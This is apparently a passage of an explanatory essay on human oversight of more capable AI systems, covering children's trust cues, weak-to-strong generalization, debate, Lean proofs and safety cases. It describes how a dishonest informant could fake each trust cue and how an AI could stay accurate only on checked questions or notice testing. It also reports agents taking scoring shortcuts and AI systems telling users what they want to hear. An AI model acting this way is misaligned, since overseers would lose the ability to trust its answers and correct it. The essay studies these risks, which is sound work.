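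Jaswal and colleagues conclude that young children have a special bias towards believing what people say. *The pragmatic role of trust in young children's interpretation of unfamiliar signals* offers another interpretation of the results with the arrow. A child who still trusts the adult might decide that this unfamiliar sign means "not here". The sentence "the sticker is under the yellow cup" is much harder to reinterpret. If so, the children who found the sticker had reinterpreted the arrow while still trusting the adult.

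Children may be even less critical of machines. In *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants*, Haber, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 310 children aged four to six to choose between two explanations of things like how fish breathe. One explained how gills work, and the other just repeated that fish breathe under water. Children preferred explanations attributed to a voice assistant over those attributed to another child or a teacher, often even when the assistant's explanation was the empty one. They were still somewhat critical. When the teacher gave the real explanations, the children split evenly on whether the teacher or the assistant was better at answering science questions. The comparison also favoured the assistant, because each child chose the assistant they knew best, while the teacher was only a picture.

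### Which cues an informant could fake

All these cues are useful as long as informants aren't trying to exploit them. The table shows how a capable and dishonest informant could fake each one.

| Cue | Who uses it | How to fake it |
|---|---|---|
| Past accuracy | Three-year-olds in simple cases, four-year-olds more flexibly | Be right whenever the judge can check |
| Confidence | Preschoolers | Sound certain |
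| Confidence that matches accuracy | Adults who are paying attention | Hesitate over a few harmless mistakes, then mislead confidently |
| Expertise | Three-year-olds, for familiar jobs | Claim a qualification |
| Completeness | Six-year-olds, and younger children after seeing a better lesson | Leave out only what the judge has never heard of |
| Kindness | Preschoolers, especially at three | Be friendly |
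| Shared interests | Five-year-olds | Hide the conflict |

A good track record is the hardest evidence to fake, if the informant can't tell which answers the judge will check. Suppose an AI system gives false answers to 5 per cent of questions, and an overseer checks 100 answers at random. The chance that all 100 are true is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent, so the overseer will almost certainly catch a false one. But this works only if the overseer can check any answer. If no person can check the answers to some questions, the system can answer all the others accurately and still mislead people about these. A model may also recognise when people are checking. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, sometimes suspected that it was being tested but didn't say so.

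An honest system could produce the same pattern by accident. In the vault example, the human simulator has a perfect record on the cases the owner can check because it reports what the owner would believe.

### Training a stronger model on a weaker one's labels

A stronger AI system might learn from an overseer's imperfect judgements without copying the mistakes. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this with a small language model in place of the human overseer. They trained the small model on a task, had it label new examples, and then trained a much larger model on those labels, including the wrong ones. The larger model usually did better than the small one.

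To measure how much better, they calculated the performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (result − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Here "weak" is the small model's accuracy, "result" is the large model's accuracy after it learns from the small model's labels, and "ceiling" is the large model's accuracy when it learns from correct labels. If weak is 60 per cent, result is 80 per cent and ceiling is 90 per cent, then the large model has recovered 20 points of the 30-point gap, or two thirds. If it had copied the small model's mistakes exactly, it would have scored 60 per cent and recovered nothing.

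Trained on labels from a teacher at about the level of GPT-2, GPT-4 recovered nearly 80 per cent of the gap on a set of language tasks. To achieve this, Burns and colleagues had to encourage GPT-4 to keep its own answer when it confidently disagreed with a label. When the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, simple training on the weak labels recovered only about 10 per cent.

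The method can work because a large model has already learned many concepts in its original training, so the labels only need to indicate which one the teacher means. If the teacher's mistakes follow no pattern, the intended concept will fit the labels better than anything else the large model can easily represent. Similarly, someone who knows dogs from wolves could look at a hundred captioned photographs, six of them captioned wrongly, and work out what the captions should have been.

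This assumes that the stronger mind already has the concept or can easily form it. In the four-block example, suppose the overseer judges by eye which blocks weigh more than 100 grams and gets three of the four right. The mind that tracks only density can get at most two right, even with correct labels, so its "ceiling" is 50 per cent, below its teacher's 75. The formula then gives (50 − 75) / (50 − 75), which is 1, as if it had recovered the whole gap. The measure makes sense only for tasks where the stronger model could outperform the weaker one if trained on correct labels.

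The overseer's mistakes may also follow a pattern. If people consistently call a perfect fake "the diamond", a stronger system can fit their labels best by learning what people believe. Burns and colleagues warned that future models may find human errors easy to imitate, and that their own models' training text probably included examples of people doing similar tasks. The method might therefore work less well for abilities that people don't have and so haven't written about.

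Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that the stronger model gains more from its teacher when the two tend to make different mistakes. This suggests that each has knowledge the other lacks, which may explain some of the improvement. They also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, which is a problem for using one AI system to catch another's errors.

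In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic asked AI agents to improve the method. Human researchers had recovered 23 per cent of the gap between two small models after a week's work, and a team of Claude agents raised this to 97 per cent. But the agents' best method made no statistically significant difference when Anthropic tried it on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4. Some agents also found shortcuts. On a set of mathematics problems, one ignored the weak teacher and had the strong model choose whichever answer it gave most often. Anthropic disqualified such results, but they show that a stronger model can score highly without learning what its overseer meant.

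Researchers can calculate these scores only because they know the correct answers. A score also doesn't show which mistakes remain. In the example with 60, 90 and 80 per cent, the errors behind the stronger model's ten-point shortfall might be scattered at random, or they might all be cases where a plan looks safe to people but isn't.

### Improving human judgements

Better human judgements would make the labels more useful. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, lists open questions about how to improve them. It covers cases where people rate the work of an AI system that knows more than they do, and assumes that the work is in fact good or bad even if nobody can tell at the time. Some of the questions are whether it would help to combine several people's ratings, give more weight to confident ones, let raters discuss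 a case first, or give them more time.

Combining ratings helps if people make independent mistakes. If each of 11 people has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 75 per cent of the time. But if they are all missing the same concept, they will tend to make the same mistake, and the majority will be no better than any one of them. Giving more weight to confident ratings may not help either, because people who lack a concept can still be confident, like young children who are quite sure that a tall glass holds more juice than a wide one when the amounts are the same.

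Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, raise the more basic question of what people's ratings measure. Decades of experiments show that a person's choice between two options can depend on irrelevant alternatives, and that people often stop looking once they find something good enough. Developers who train an AI system on such ratings may teach it these quirks along with people's real preferences. Voudouris and colleagues point out that AI systems already often tell users what they want to hear.

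Like children, human raters may judge an expert by surface features such as tone and confidence. AISI asks whether AI systems give off similar signals, and whether researchers could find them by looking inside a model. A signal in a model's internal activity would be harder for the model to fake than a tone of voice, but someone would still have to establish what the signal means.

Other questions on AISI's list are about help from AI. Would people judge an answer better if they could question the system that gave it? Do people ignore good advice or follow bad advice when weaker AI systems assist them? If one copy of a strong system pointed out flaws in another copy's argument, could people tell which copy was right?

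A critic of this kind could show an adult what a better answer would include, as the fully informative teacher did for four-year-olds. For instance, it could prompt the owner of the mirror-image dog to ask whether the dog can digest ordinary food, and the owner would understand the answer without knowing any chemistry. But this helps only if the critic can put the problem in terms the judge understands.

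Exposing a bad argument also has to be easier than hiding its flaws. AISI describes experiments at OpenAI in 2020 in which dishonest human debaters won by using ambiguous language or making complicated arguments whose mistakes were hard to find. The researchers proposed a form of cross-examination to deal with the ambiguity, but later experiments with people have not used it. A newer set of rules, prover-estimator debate, avoids the problem of hidden flaws under certain theoretical conditions. AISI lists testing it with people as future work.

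### Valid proofs and the questions they answer

In mathematics, people can check an argument without following it, by putting it through a program such as Lean. The result doesn't depend on how the proof's author sounds or how often they have been right before, and a misleading author can't get an invalid step accepted. If Lean verified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, people would know that the hypothesis was true even if nobody yet fully understood the proof.

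Lean confirms that a formal statement follows from its assumptions, but a person still has to check that the statement means what they think it means. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) describes one team that asked an AI system to formalize the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture in Lean. Lean's library did not contain the advanced number theory the proof needed, so the system filled the gap with placeholders. Lean accepted the result even though it proved nothing. Another team succeeded by openly assuming the two deepest theorems instead of proving them. Anyone who relies on that version has to know that those theorems are established mathematics.

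A statement can also be true for an uninteresting reason. "Every plan that passes all our tests is safe" is true if no plan passes all the tests. And if someone has defined "safe" as "the camera shows the diamond in place", a system could give a valid proof that a plan is safe even though the plan lets a thief take the diamond. Park points out more generally that a valid proof may rest on false premises or answer a badly specified question. Park still wants AI systems to put their most important claims into a form that a machine can check. People would then only have to examine the definitions, the assumptions and the final statement, which may be much shorter than the proof.

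The Riemann hypothesis is easy to state formally, because mathematicians have agreed for more than a century on what it says. The claim "this AI system will not deceive anyone" would be difficult to state formally, because nobody has a formal definition of deception that covers every case people care about. If an AI system wrote the definition, the overseer would still have to judge whether the system's concept matched their own.

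### An attack on lattice cryptography

A discovery in November 2026 shows how much people may still have to decide after a computer has checked a proof. Lattice cryptography protects information with problems about regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, such as finding the grid point closest to a given position. Cryptographers expect these problems to be hard even for quantum computers. NIST, the US standards agency, has based two standards on them, ML-KEM for sharing secret keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures.

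According to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026), Anthropic published four papers on 30 November with results found by an internal Claude model. One describes a new attack, and the other three support the security of some kinds of lattice system. Lean has checked the proofs.

The attack is a quantum algorithm that solves certain problems about specially structured lattices in quasi-polynomial time. The number of steps grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size *n*, but much more slowly than an exponential such as 2ⁿ. A typical example is *n* raised to the power log₂ *n*. If *n* is 1,024, then *n*² is about a million, this quasi-polynomial is about 10³⁰, and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰⁸. These figures illustrate the term and are not the number of steps the attack takes. A quasi-polynomial algorithm can be a major theoretical advance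 and still take far too long to run.

Someone who uses ML-KEM wants to know whether anyone can read their messages, not how fast a number grows. The answer depends on whether the standard uses the kind of lattice problem the theorem covers, how many steps the attack would take at the sizes people use, and how much others are likely to improve the attack. A proof can settle the first question and perhaps the second, if someone states them precisely, but not the third.

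The same month, a panel of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* that the attack does not break either standard. The panel expected the attack to improve and advised organisations to keep moving to cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers. On 3 December, NIST said in its *Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

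The cryptographers could do this because they already had the concept "breaks ML-KEM" and Claude had stated its results in terms they knew. If Claude had instead proved a theorem about a property nobody had heard of, Lean could have confirmed the theorem just as easily. But the panel would have had to learn what the property was before it could say whether anyone's messages were at risk.

### Whether safety decisions require understanding

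Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, argue that nobody can make a well-justified decision to release an advanced AI system without understanding it well enough. Developers can defend such a decision with a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is safe enough for a particular use. A good safety case used to show that its writers understood the system too. Barrett and colleagues worry that this is no longer true, because people write and review safety cases under time pressure and AI can produce a coherent argument that no person has thought through.

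Barrett and colleagues would therefore have decision-makers demonstrate their understanding separately. Someone deciding whether to release a system would have to show they can explain the case for its safety, reason from it, use it to make predictions, challenge it, and revise it when something changes. The decision-maker would also list what they don't understand and say whether it matters. They don't have to understand everything, and simplifications are acceptable if they are close enough to the truth for the decision. Barrett and colleagues worked through the method for an imaginary robotics company that wants an AI agent to write its code. They designed tests of understanding but haven't yet given them to anyone, so we don't yet know whether people who pass would make better decisions.

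Others think a good record can be enough. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, discusses the philosopher Joseph Raz's theory that people should follow an authority if this helps them do what they already have reason to do. On this theory, they need to assess how well the authority's advice has turned out, but they don't need to understand its reasoning. John Rawls, by contrast, held that those with political power must be able to justify how they use it with reasons that citizens can follow. On his view, an AI system that governed well for reasons nobody could grasp would still lack legitimacy.

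Medicine provides some support for Raz. Scientists still don't fully understand how general anaesthetics cause unconsciousness. Patients reasonably accept them anyway, because doctors have given them to millions of people and kept track of who woke up, which they can tell without a theory of anaesthesia.

Rost objects that Raz's theory applies only where people can judge the results for themselves, and that a much more capable AI could make this impossible. Rost also argues that several safeguards might fail together. People ordinarily hold an institution to account, challenge its decisions and correct its mistakes in separate ways, so one safeguard can make up for the failure of another. But all three require people to be able to tell what the institution has done.

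The disagreement is therefore partly about what people have to understand. If they can recognise good and bad results, and failures are small enough to learn from, it seems excessive to insist that they also understand how the system reasons. Anaesthetics meet both conditions, but the decision to release a system that might cause a catastrophe does not, because there is no long record of similar decisions and people might not survive a bad result. People then have to rely on an argument about what the system will do, and someone has to be able to tell whether that argument is good.

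Barrett and colleagues suggest that knowing people can't understand a highly advanced AI may itself be useful, since that could be a reason not to release it. Their list of things the decision-maker doesn't understand would help here, but it can include only gaps that the decision-maker knows about. Someone who couldn't follow a proof could list that, but the owner of the mirror-image dog would not have known there was anything to list.
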